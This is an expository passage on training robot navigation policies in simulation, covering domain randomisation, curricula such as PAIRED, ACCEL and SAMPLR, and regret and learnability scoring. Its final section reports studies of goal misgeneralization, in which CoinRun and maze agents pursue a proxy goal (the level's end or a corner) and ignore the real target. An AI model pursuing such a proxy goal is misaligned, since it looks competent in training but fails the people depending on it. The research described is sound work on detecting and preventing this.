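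A policy trained on 50 maps succeeded on 65% of unseen maps. When the researchers treated collisions as a separate quantity to keep low, instead of simply penalizing them in the reward, success rose to 74% with the same number of training maps. Training on more maps also reached 74%.

The number of maps seemed to matter more on a physical robot. Each policy made three attempts on each of three real courses. The ordinary policy trained on 50 maps succeeded in two of its nine attempts, the one with the collision limit in six, and the ordinary policy trained on 250 maps in all nine. Nine attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the difference between two successes and nine is unlikely to be chance.

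### Why more layouts cannot remove a rule

With a fixed set of N layouts, training maximises the average return over that set:

J_N(π) = (1/N) · Σ V(π, θᵢ)

As N grows, this average approaches J(π), the average over everything the generator can produce. More layouts therefore stop a policy from exploiting accidents of a small set, but a policy can still increase J by relying on whatever is frequent in the generator's output. A larger set also reproduces the generator's bias more accurately. If the generator puts the charger on the left 95% of the time, the share will typically be within about 2 percentage points of 95% in a set of 100 layouts, and within about 0.2 points in a set of 10,000.

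A larger set does help with rare exceptions, provided the generator produces them. If 5% of generated layouts have the charger on the right, a set of ten has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including none of them, and a set of 100 has a 0.6% chance. But in CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so an agent could not learn the difference between finding the coin and running to the right, even from two million levels. Other researchers later moved the coin to test for this difference.

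Varying other features, such as wall colour, also leaves the rule in place, so the designer has to change the generator itself. Cobbe and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Justesen and colleagues, in which success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generators produced the training levels.

### How often an exception has to occur

A designer who adds exceptions to a generator has to decide how common to make them. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, studied this with a simulated agent that had to reach an invisible goal in the corner of a small maze. A pink wall blocked a shortcut to the goal, but in each training episode it was open with probability p. The agent could see the wall's colour and distance. Training continued for six million steps after an agent began to reach the goal regularly.

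All agents quickly learned the long way round. By the end of training, agents with p = 0.1 took the shortcut in about half of the test episodes in which it was open, and those with p of 0.3 or more took it nearly every time.

These agents did not face the trade-off of the robot looking for its charger, because they could see whether the wall was open. Their best policy was to use the shortcut whenever it was there, however rarely that happened. The agents with p = 0.1 apparently had too little practice to learn this. Liu and Borisyuk say that with longer training all agents might have learned to use the shortcut fully. The threshold between 10% and 30% is therefore specific to this maze and length of training, and could be very different for another task.

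A designer can make an exception more common in training than it will be in deployment. This does little harm when the robot can see which case it is in, as with the pink wall, and it can do little harm even when the robot cannot. For example, if the charger is on the right in 30% of training layouts instead of 5%, going left first is still the best policy, and the robot gets six times as much practice at turning back from an empty corridor.

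### Randomising appearance and physics

Domain randomisation relies on variation within a range. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network trained on sufficiently varied simulated images would work on real ones without further training. The network had to locate a small geometric object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, a program randomly chose a pattern for every surface, the lights, the camera position and up to ten other objects. The patterns were plain colours, gradients and chequerboards, and were not meant to look realistic. On 480 real photographs, the network's estimates were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation.

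The ranges differed greatly between features. Surfaces could have any colour, but the camera stayed within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around its approximate real position, and the table's height never changed. An object's colour is unrelated to its position, so a network can learn to ignore colour, and varying it very widely does little harm. Similarly, a robot that only has to avoid walls can learn to ignore their colour.

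The best action depends on friction, weight and motor delays, so a policy has to either find out their actual values or choose actions that work tolerably across the whole range. The width of the range needs the most care for these features.

### When theory supports randomisation

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, give conditions under which randomising such hidden quantities provably works. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds, one for each combination of settings, and assume that training finds the policy with the best average return when all worlds are equally likely. They measure the policy's loss in the real world as

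Gap(π) = V* − V(π)

where V* is the best return possible in the real world and V(π) is the return of the trained policy there. Their results need the following conditions:

- The real world is one of the simulated worlds.
- The robot can get from any situation to any other in a limited number of steps on average, so no mistake is final.
- The policy has memory, so it can work out which world it is in from what happens.
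- If there are infinitely many worlds, as when friction can take any value between two limits, training has some chance of drawing a world close to the real one, and the policy earns similar returns in such nearby worlds.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose there are M equally likely worlds, and some policy loses at most C in each of them, perhaps by first testing the floor and then acting on the result. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses in all M worlds add up to at most M · C. In the worst case, all of that loss occurs in the real world, so the gap is at most M · C. With infinitely many worlds, the limit becomes

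Gap ≤ C/ν + L · ε

Here ν is the probability that training draws a world within distance ε of the real one, and L measures how quickly the policy's return changes with distance.

Chen and colleagues show that C grows roughly with the square root of the episode's length. If an episode is 100 times as long, the bound on the total loss is about 10 times as large, and the bound on the loss per step falls to about a tenth. The robot makes its worst mistakes while it is finding out which world it is in, and a long episode spreads the resulting loss over more steps. The guarantee is therefore weaker for short episodes.

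The formula also gives a reason to avoid unnecessarily wide ranges. Doubling the range of one uniformly drawn quantity halves the chance of drawing a value close to the real one, so ν halves and the bound C/ν doubles. Doubling the ranges of ten independent quantities divides ν by 2^10, or 1,024. The actual loss may rise much less, because the bound allows for the unlikely case in which all the loss falls on the real world.

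Many navigation tasks don't meet the condition that no mistake is final. In the Fraunhofer experiments, for example, a collision ended the attempt. Chen and colleagues construct a case without this condition in which the gap grows in proportion to episode length, the fastest any policy's loss can grow. The theory also assumes that training finds the policy that performs best on average, which becomes harder as the worlds become more varied.

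### Why a wide range can make a robot slow

For example, a robot turns a corner and sees an obstacle 1 metre ahead. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = √(2 · μ · g · d)

where μ is the friction between wheels and floor, g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and d is the distance. On the floor where the robot will work, μ is 0.6, and the robot could safely drive at 3.4 metres per second. If training includes floors with μ from 0.4 to 0.8, a policy that cannot tell floors apart and must never crash has to stay below 2.8. If the range goes down to 0.1, the limit is 1.4, and the robot drives at less than half the safe speed because of floors it will never meet. A policy with memory could recover much of this speed by braking hard once, where there is room, and noting how quickly it slows down.

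*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) tested controllers on two physical racing drones of different sizes, trained with each drone's measured parameters randomised by 0, 10, 20 or 30%. Controllers trained without randomisation failed on the real drones. More randomisation made the others more robust but slower.

Finding the best width for the range of variation probably requires trials on the task itself. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared three learning algorithms on several control tasks, with no randomisation and with four ranges of different widths. A narrow range often improved performance under changed physics, but wider ones could undo some of the improvement, and the best width depended on both the task and the algorithm. Some methods widen the ranges automatically as the policy improves.

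For precise or fast movements, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important physical properties first and then randomising over the remaining uncertainty. It also warns against implausible combinations of settings. For instance, if a program draws a robot's mass and its resistance to turning independently, some simulated robots will be heavy but turn as easily as light ones, and the policy will train partly on bodies that cannot exist.

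Widening the ranges does not help with an effect that the simulator has no setting for. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that randomising a simulator's physical settings is equivalent to adding forces at the robot's joints, in a form determined by the simulator's equations. Some behaviour of real motors and gears does not fit that form, such as cogging torque, a magnetic pull inside a motor that varies with its position. So they trained a humanoid robot with added forces from a small neural network whose weights were randomly redrawn every episode. In their tests, the resulting policies coped better with unfamiliar conditions than those trained by ordinary randomisation, both in simulation and on the robot.

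### Object positions in AffordSim

*AffordSim* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training should cover exactly the range of positions the robot will meet. The task was for a robot arm to pick up a banana and put it on a plate. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations that a program generated in simulation. In training, the banana's position varied within a square window whose size differed between policies. In the tests on a real arm, the window was always 10 centimetres wide.

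Li and colleagues used three demonstrations per square centimetre for every window, so larger windows had proportionally more demonstrations. The best policy was Pi 0.5, a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The last column adds up the results of the four policies that succeeded at least once and leaves out a fifth that never succeeded.

| Training window | Demonstrations | Pi 0.5 | Four policies together |
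|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 300 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 40 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 40 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 40 |

Pi 0.5 did best when trained with a window twice as wide as the one used in the tests, and slightly worse with the widest window. Li and colleagues conclude that training beyond the deployment range can help, but that success does not keep rising as the range grows.

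However, the drop from 50% to 40% is a difference of one success in ten attempts. A policy with a true success rate of 50% would succeed in four or fewer of ten attempts 38% of the time, and telling 50% and 40% apart reliably would take nearly 400 attempts per window. Even the rise from three successes to five could be chance. If the true success rate were 40% for all four windows, all four results could easily have occurred. The evidence for varying the position at all is stronger, because the four policies' combined successes rose from 2 to 7 with the same number of demonstrations.

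The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the window's width from the effect of the amount of data. The 20-centimetre window came with four times as many demonstrations as the 10-centimetre one, and the extra demonstrations alone may have helped. Training on 1,200 demonstrations within the 10-centimetre window would show how much of the gain came from the wider range. Without that comparison, a designer has some reason to extend the range a little beyond the expected positions, but not to collect the 2,700 demonstrations used for the widest window.

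## Adapting the training layouts as the policy learns

A fixed mixture of layouts suits a policy poorly both early and late in training. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches its goal, and its untrained policy chooses turns at random. In a maze with one fork, it reaches the goal half the time. If it has to take the right turn at ten forks in a row, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, and the failures don't show which turns were right. Late in training, the same policy may solve most of the layouts, so another success teaches it almost nothing.

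A designer can instead use a curriculum, starting with easy, structured layouts and changing them as the policy improves. The simplifications in the early layouts then do less lasting harm, as long as later layouts remove them. The designer still needs a way to tell which layouts are harder and when the policy has improved enough to train on them.

### Terrain curricula for legged robots

Some terrain has a natural scale of difficulty. For example, a designer might build simulated stairs with step heights from 2 to 20 centimetres, in 2-centimetre increments, and start every robot on the lowest. A robot that reaches the top of its stairs moves up to the next height in its next episode, and one that covers less than half of them moves down a height. A robot that climbs the 20-centimetre steps restarts at a random height, so that the policy keeps practising the easier ones. With thousands of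 simulated robots, the mix of heights follows the policy's ability, and the designer doesn't have to schedule when the steps get higher.

In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained simulated two-legged walkers on terrain with stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Walkers lost 100 points for falling. Those that met too much hard terrain did badly, and the researchers suspect they had learned to avoid falling instead of trying to move forward. The walkers were simulated and moved in only two dimensions, so this is limited evidence about physical robots.

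The stairs example also relies on thresholds that someone has to set. POET, a 2019 method that evolves terrain for the same kind of walker, keeps a terrain only if the walker's return on it is between 50 and 300. Those limits suit one walker and one reward, so a designer with another robot would have to find new ones. There is also no single scale of difficulty once the terrain varies in several ways. ALP-GMM, an older curriculum method, performed poorly when Parker-Holder and colleagues let eight terrain settings vary, up from two in an earlier test.

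### Widening each range at its edge

OpenAI's robot hand was trained with a curriculum over many simulation settings at once. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in simulation to handle the cube with five fingers. Standard software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to make the turns. The simulation could not exactly match the real hand's friction, motor delays and other properties. For an earlier task, the team had manually chosen fixed ranges for such settings, which required a lot of tuning and repeated tests on the robot.

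Their new method, automatic domain randomisation, sets the ranges during training:

1. Every physical setting starts with a range of zero width, at the value calibrated to the real hand.
2. The program picks one setting and fixes it at the lower or upper end of its range. It draws all the other settings at random from their own ranges.
3. The policy runs under these conditions, and the program records how many goals it reaches, such as a quarter turn of a face.
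4. After enough runs at that end of the range, the program averages the results. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the end outwards by a small step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the end back inwards.

Between tests, the policy trains on ordinary episodes, with every setting drawn from its current range. If friction starts at 1.0 and the step is 0.05, the range widens to 1.0–1.05 the first time the policy's average result at the upper end is good enough, and the next test at that end uses 1.05.

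The policy trained in simulation solved the cube on the physical hand. Training used 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, ran for several months, and added up to about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The widening ranges were one of several changes that may have contributed to this success. The team also built a better model of the hand's finger joints, which improved performance significantly, and changed the simulation, the algorithm and the network while training continued. Akkaya and colleagues report signs that the policy adjusted to the hand during use, as expected of a policy that has trained on many different hands and has memory, which the recurrent layer provided.

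The method tests one end of one range at a time, so it does not check whether the policy copes with slippery fingers, slow motors and a large cube together. Training seldom covers such combinations either. With ten independent settings, the chance that all ten fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion. The method also needs settings that a program can increase in small steps, unlike the arrangement of a maze.

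### Choosing layouts by regret

One extra block in a maze may change nothing, double the length of the route or cut off the goal. To handle such cases, Dennis and colleagues proposed unsupervised environment design, in which the designer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of the blocks, and a program chooses layouts based on how well the policy is performing.

Choosing the layouts where the policy earns least favours mazes with no way to the goal. Dennis and colleagues saw a similar effect with a simulated one-legged hopper and an opponent that could push on its joints. The opponent earned reward by lowering the hopper's return. When they removed the limits on the opponent's strength, the hopper's return fell to zero and stayed there.

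They therefore chose layouts by regret, which measures how far the policy's return on a layout falls short of the best return possible there:

Regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. The table shows made-up returns for four mazes, where the robot earns less reward the longer it takes.

| Maze | Best possible return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
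| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight corridor, mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Two turns, often failed | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Twelve turns, never solved | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Selecting mazes for high regret excludes impossible mazes and mazes the policy has already mastered. It also favors a two-turn maze over a twelve-turn one, because a shorter route earns more reward, so difficulty tends to rise gradually.

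Training then becomes a contest in which the program raises the policy's regret and the policy lowers it. If they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone, the policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that such a policy succeeds in every solvable layout, provided that some policy can do so and that the reward clearly separates success from failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that this kind of training also made proxy goals less common in grid worlds, though it did not eliminate them.

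The guarantee covers only layouts that the designer's settings can produce, and nobody has shown that training reaches the equilibrium. A practical obstacle is that the best possible return on a new layout is unknown.

### PAIRED, with a second agent as the yardstick

Dennis and colleagues estimate the best return with a second agent, called the antagonist. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks together: the antagonist, a builder that creates mazes, and the protagonist, which is the policy the researchers want.

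1. The builder places the starting point, the goal and then the blocks, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The builder and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The builder gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail in it. Its mazes began with few blocks and short routes and became more complex as the agents improved.

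The researchers then tested the protagonists in human-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED policies solved 40% of attempts in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze. Policies trained against a builder that minimised their return solved 10% in Labyrinth and none in Maze, and policies trained on uniformly random blocks solved neither. Random blocks rarely line up into walls, as the earlier calculation showed, whereas the PAIRED builder produced wall-like structures without any instructions about mazes.

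The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both agents fail in a hard but solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the builder gets no reward for proposing that maze. In a later car-racing experiment, the builder found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist's driving. The tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy ones. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that PAIRED can match the methods described next if all three networks get an extra reward for varied behaviour and the agents also learn by imitation.

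### Robust prioritised level replay

A designer can avoid training a builder by generating random layouts and keeping the useful ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, call their version of this idea robust prioritised level replay. It repeats a simple choice:

- Some of the time, the program generates a new random layout and runs the policy there without letting it learn. It estimates the regret and stores the layout if the estimate is high enough.
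- Otherwise, it draws a stored layout, favouring high estimates and layouts it has not used for a while. The policy trains on this layout, and the program updates the estimate.

Training on new layouts, as the original method did, uses experience that would otherwise be thrown away, but it pulls the policy towards whatever works in typical random layouts. Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium this can raise the worst-case regret above its minimum by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns, where p is the share of training on replayed layouts. With returns between 0 and 1 and half of training on replayed layouts, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound falls to 0 when all training is on replayed layouts.

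The program estimates regret from a second network that many reinforcement learning algorithms already use. At each step t, this network predicts the return that the policy will still earn, v(oₜ), from the observation oₜ. After the step, the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γ · v(oₜ₊₁) − v(oₜ)

where rₜ is the reward and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that discounts later rewards. One estimate of regret, the positive value loss, averages the errors in the upward direction over the T steps of an episode:

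(1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ · δₖ , 0 )

The inner sum runs from step t to the end, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. In a maze with a single reward of 1 at the goal and with γ = λ = 1, the inner sum equals the final return minus the prediction at step t. If the network predicted a 60% chance of success throughout, a success scores 0.4 and a failure scores 0. The idea is that doing better than predicted shows that better returns are possible in that layout.

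The other estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, uses the best return R_max that the policy has ever achieved on the layout:

(1/T) · Σₜ (R_max − v(oₜ))

If the policy once earned 0.9 and the network now predicts 0.4, the estimate is 0.5. Neither estimate requires the best possible policy, but both miss layouts the policy has never solved. For the twelve-turn maze in the table, both would be zero or lower, although the true regret is 0.5.

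In ten training runs per method, policies trained with replay for well under 250 million steps did significantly better in human-designed mazes than PAIRED policies trained for 3 billion. The team also trained policies to drive simulated cars around random tracks using images, and tested them on 20 tracks copied from Formula 1 circuits, which were too complex for the training generator to produce. The robust version beat the original replay method on these circuits with half as many updates. Training on ordinary random tracks worked moderately well, because the car earned reward all along the track and random tracks sometimes contained sharp bends. The case for adapting layouts is weaker when a random generator already produces the important situations and the policy gets frequent rewards.

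### One maze through an ACCEL cycle

Random search rarely finds a complex maze, and replaying stored mazes does not make them more complex. ACCEL, a method from Parker-Holder and colleagues, adds an editing step. After the policy trains on a stored layout, the program makes a few random changes to a copy of it. The policy then runs on the copy without learning, and the program stores the copy if the policy's estimated regret on it is high. In their maze experiments, the process started from empty rooms.

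The drawings show one small maze, with S for the start, G for the goal and X for a block. The robot cannot move diagonally.

```
  A            B            C            D
. . . . G    . . . . G    G . . . .    . . . X G
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . X
X X X . .    X X X X .    X X X X .    X X X X .
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .
S . . . .    S . . . .    S . . . .    S . . . .
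```

Suppose the store contains maze A, which the policy solves 60% of the time. If the predictions are accurate, A's average score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The policy trains on A, and the program then adds one block to a copy of A to make maze B. The shortest route still takes eight steps, but the number of routes of that length falls from 17 to five. The policy solves B 30% of the time, so B's average score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the lowest-scoring maze in the store has a score of 0.15, B replaces that maze.

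In a later cycle, the program draws B and edits it. Moving the goal gives C, where the shortest route takes 12 steps and doubles back behind the wall. If the policy sometimes solves C, the program may add it to the store. Adding two blocks gives D, where the goal can't be reached, so D scores zero and the program discards it. Meanwhile, the policy learns to solve A every time, so A's score falls to zero.

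The wall in B is more likely to arise this way than in a random layout, because the program only had to add the last block. This works if small edits usually change regret only slightly, as Parker-Holder and colleagues assume. C begins with nearly the same view as B but requires a different route, so the policy also gets practice at telling similar mazes apart.

In test mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training, ACCEL policies solved 53% and robust replay policies 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful policies mostly kept a wall on their left, a rule that works when all the walls connect. If the goal stood in the middle of a maze, away from the outer wall and everything attached to it, a robot that started at the outer wall and followed this rule would circle forever. A regularity that the larger mazes shared probably helped these policies generalise to them.

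For the two-legged walker, the researchers compared success rates after ten training runs per method, with five terrain settings in training.

| Test terrain | Replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs, absent from training | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Extreme stumps, pits and roughness together | 1% | 2% | 12% |

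ACCEL did best in every row, although its lead on pits is within the margin of error. Editing improved the results for both mazes and walkers, and starting from simple layouts mattered more for walkers. The curriculum helped little with stairs, which the settings could not produce.

### When the estimates favour mastered layouts

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked what these regret estimates actually measure. They used a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner, in mazes about as tight as those of a real robot-navigation competition. From one replay-trained policy they collected 2,500 mazes, with equal numbers at each level of success from never to always. They compared the two estimates with learnability, which they define, following earlier work, as

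p · (1 − p)

where p is the policy's success rate in a maze. The first factor is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time, and falls to zero for mazes it always or never solves.

The maximum Monte Carlo estimate did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that the replay program would still have chosen many mastered mazes. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the prediction network causes these problems, because it gets little information from a robot that sees only nearby walls.

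A short calculation supports this. In the simplified maze with one reward of 1, a success scores 1 − v and a failure scores 0, so the average positive value loss is p · (1 − v). If the prediction v equals p, as the ACCEL example assumed, the score equals learnability, p · (1 − p). If the network cannot distinguish the mazes and predicts the same v for every maze, the score rises with p and is highest for mazes that the policy always solves. Maximum Monte Carlo would then give the same score, 1 − v, to every maze the policy has solved at least once.

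The researchers' alternative, Sampling For Learnability, measures success directly. With typical settings, it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random mazes and run the policy in each for up to 2,000 steps, without learning.
2. Calculate p · (1 − p) for each maze and keep the best 1,000.
3. Train for 50 updates, taking half the mazes from this set and half fresh from the generator.
4. Discard the set and start again.

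To compare methods, the team generated 10,000 solvable mazes and ran each policy ten times in every maze. They then reran each policy in the mazes where it had done worst and reported the new success rate, because a maze can look hard just from bad luck in the first run. With a single robot, all the methods had similar averages over the full set, but policies trained on layouts chosen for learnability did better in their worst mazes. These policies also beat the alternatives with four robots at once and in two grid-world benchmarks, although most methods did about equally well in one benchmark's hand-designed mazes.

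The problem seems to be the estimates of regret, not regret itself. For the single robot, the team also tried selecting only solvable mazes and scoring them by failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to true regret. This did as well as learnability. Without the restriction to solvable mazes, it performed poorly because it kept choosing impossible ones.

A designer whose robot's task ends in either success or failure should therefore probably try scoring layouts by learnability before estimating regret, especially since it is easier to implement. Learnability scoring needs a fast simulator for the extra runs, and Rutherford and colleagues studied only tasks with a yes-or-no outcome and no randomness in the environment. The worst-case test draws its mazes from the training generator, so it finds rare difficult mazes but cannot detect reliance on the generator's rules. Neither this study nor the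 PAIRED, replay and ACCEL experiments included physical trials, so the benefit of these methods for real robots remains a reasonable guess.

### Language models as layout editors

Searching through random layouts gets harder as the layouts get richer. Random edits to a furnished home would mostly produce implausible layouts, such as ones with chairs in doorways. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model to choose the edits. The model receives an overhead picture of a ProcTHOR house with the robot's path drawn in. It identifies whether the robot succeeded and any weaknesses, such as passing too close to furniture, and suggests what to change. In a second role, the model picks one object at a time to move or turn. A separate program slides the object towards its new position and stops it before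 it hits anything.

In the team's example, the model narrowed the passages around the furniture, and the team judged the result more realistic than random changes. But the paper is only a proof of concept. The team did not train a robot on the edited houses or compare the method with others, so its effect on a policy is still unknown. The model also sometimes predicted incorrectly where a move would leave an object, so the team experimented with showing it the new picture and letting it correct the mistake. The stated aim is to find solvable houses where the robot does worst, so the check for solvability is essential.

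Yeo and colleagues describe several systems related to theirs. Eurekaverse uses a language model to write code for terrain on which four-legged robots practise parkour, and OMNI-EPIC generates both the environment and the reward in code. ADD uses regret to guide a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images. Genie, a learned world model, can generate whole scenes from a description. Yeo and colleagues chose ProcTHOR over Genie because a written prompt does not give precise control over where each object goes. Moving one table by 20 centimetres, for example, still requires an explicit layout.

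### False odds about what the robot cannot see

Adaptive selection changes how often each situation occurs in training. This does little harm if the robot can see which situation it is in before it has to act, but it can mislead a robot that has to guess. At the junction with two corridors, a robot that goes left first has zero regret when the charger is on the left. When the charger is on the right, the robot drives 30 metres instead of 10, a regret of 20 metres. A program that selects for regret will therefore replay layouts with the charger on the right. Once these make up more than half of training, the best policy is to go right first, and the program switches to layouts with the charger on the left.

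If this contest settles, the two layouts are equally likely and the robot searches the corridors in random order, with an average regret of 10 metres in each layout. This policy is sensible if the designer knows nothing about the building. But if the charger is on the left 95% of the time, the robot drives 20 metres on average, whereas searching left first would average 11. If training stops while the policy still goes right first, the average is 29. Selecting layouts by learnability does not avoid the problem. If a robot has time for only one corridor and chooses at random, it succeeds half the time in both layouts, so both keep the highest possible learnability score even though no policy can do better in one without doing worse in the other.

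*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a game. An agent had to break through the doors of up to eight rooms and then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct in 70% of deployment layouts and earned 3 points, while the banana earned 10 points in the other 30%. Always choosing the banana therefore earns more on average, 3.0 points against 2.1 for always choosing the apple. Under regret-based replay, the correct fruit kept switching during training, and the policies did worse than those trained on random layouts. Jiang's thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), describes biased data of this kind as a drawback of using a curriculum.

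One remedy is to let the program choose everything except the hidden fact, which it samples at the true probabilities. When the apple was correct in 70% of training layouts, replay could still increase the number of rooms gradually, and the policies performed best. But the policies then get no extra practice with rare events, such as turning back from an empty corridor.

Jiang and colleagues therefore developed a correction, SAMPLR, that keeps the extra practice. At every step of a replayed layout:

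1. The policy chooses an action from what it has observed so far.
2. The program copies the current situation into a second simulator and redraws the hidden facts there, using the true odds and everything the policy has observed.
3. The program carries out the action in the copy, and the policy learns from the result there.

Suppose the program replays many layouts with the charger on the right. At the junction, the robot has no evidence of where the charger is, so the copy puts it on the left 95% of the time and the policy learns to go left first. Once the robot reaches the end of the left corridor and finds it empty, the charger can only be on the right, so the copy always puts it there. The robot therefore gets frequent practice at turning back without learning to overestimate how often it will need to.

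The team tested SAMPLR on simulated race tracks with patches of invisible ice. Under the true distribution, ice covered about 6% of the track on average. The table gives scores on copies of Formula 1 circuits, averaged over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test track | Random tracks | Replay | Replay with ice at true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
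| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

Both remedies did equally well at the true odds of ice, and SAMPLR did better on very icy tracks, so the extra practice had not made the cars too cautious elsewhere. Uncorrected replay gave the policy too little practice on ice, even though ice is difficult, probably because returns are higher on dry tracks and the regret estimates grow with the returns. Adaptive selection therefore does not always exaggerate dangers, so designers should record how often each hidden condition occurs in training.

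SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be set to any situation, and most can do this or be modified to. It also needs the true odds, which are known in a game of chance. Weather records might supply the odds of ice, but somebody would have to survey buildings to learn where chargers usually are.

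## Preventing location from standing in for the goal

Adaptive selection can only choose among the layouts that a generator can produce. If all of them have the charger at the end of the left corridor, no choice among them will teach a robot to look for the charger.

Suppose that the charger is now in plain view from the junction, and that the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching it. Another designer might give the same reward for reaching the end of the left corridor. In these layouts, the two rules would pay out at the same moment in every episode, whatever the robot did. With R for the intended reward and R̃ for the other one,

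V_R(π, θ) = V_R̃(π, θ)

for every policy π and every training layout θ, so the training averages are equal too. More episodes therefore cannot favour the charger over the corridor, and turning left is probably easier to learn than recognising a charger.

### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, the game Cobbe and colleagues had used to measure overfitting. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the end reliably.

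The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had kept their skills but used them to pursue a proxy goal.

Next, the team trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. They counted how often agents died or got stuck separately from how often they reached the end without the coin. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000, made agents miss it far less often, and moving it in more levels helped further.

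A second experiment used mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse still went to that corner.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs right will hit some displaced coins on its way, so its success rate can suggest that it is partly pursuing the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. They also wrote a script that ignored the screen and chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The script collected the coin in 55.50% of levels.

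The difference of 3.63 percentage points is probably too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was looking for coins. The trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it survived longer and passed more coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

Another way to check is to make the coin invisible. Shah, Varma and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with their own CoinRun agent, which earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have. In all three results, seeing the coin had little influence on where the agents went.

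### How far to move the goal

Shah and colleagues also asked how widely a designer has to spread the coins. They used a different learning algorithm and trained a network with memory on nearly 100 million levels. When the coin was always at the end, their agents had the same fault as the earlier ones, despite training on about a thousand times as many levels.

They then trained agents with the coin anywhere between a chosen point and the end of the level, and tested each agent on several such ranges. Training with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect it wherever it lay in the tests. These results are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

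Elsewhere, 20% may not be enough. In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and varied its size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the mouse got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it still relied on the corner until the region was quite large.

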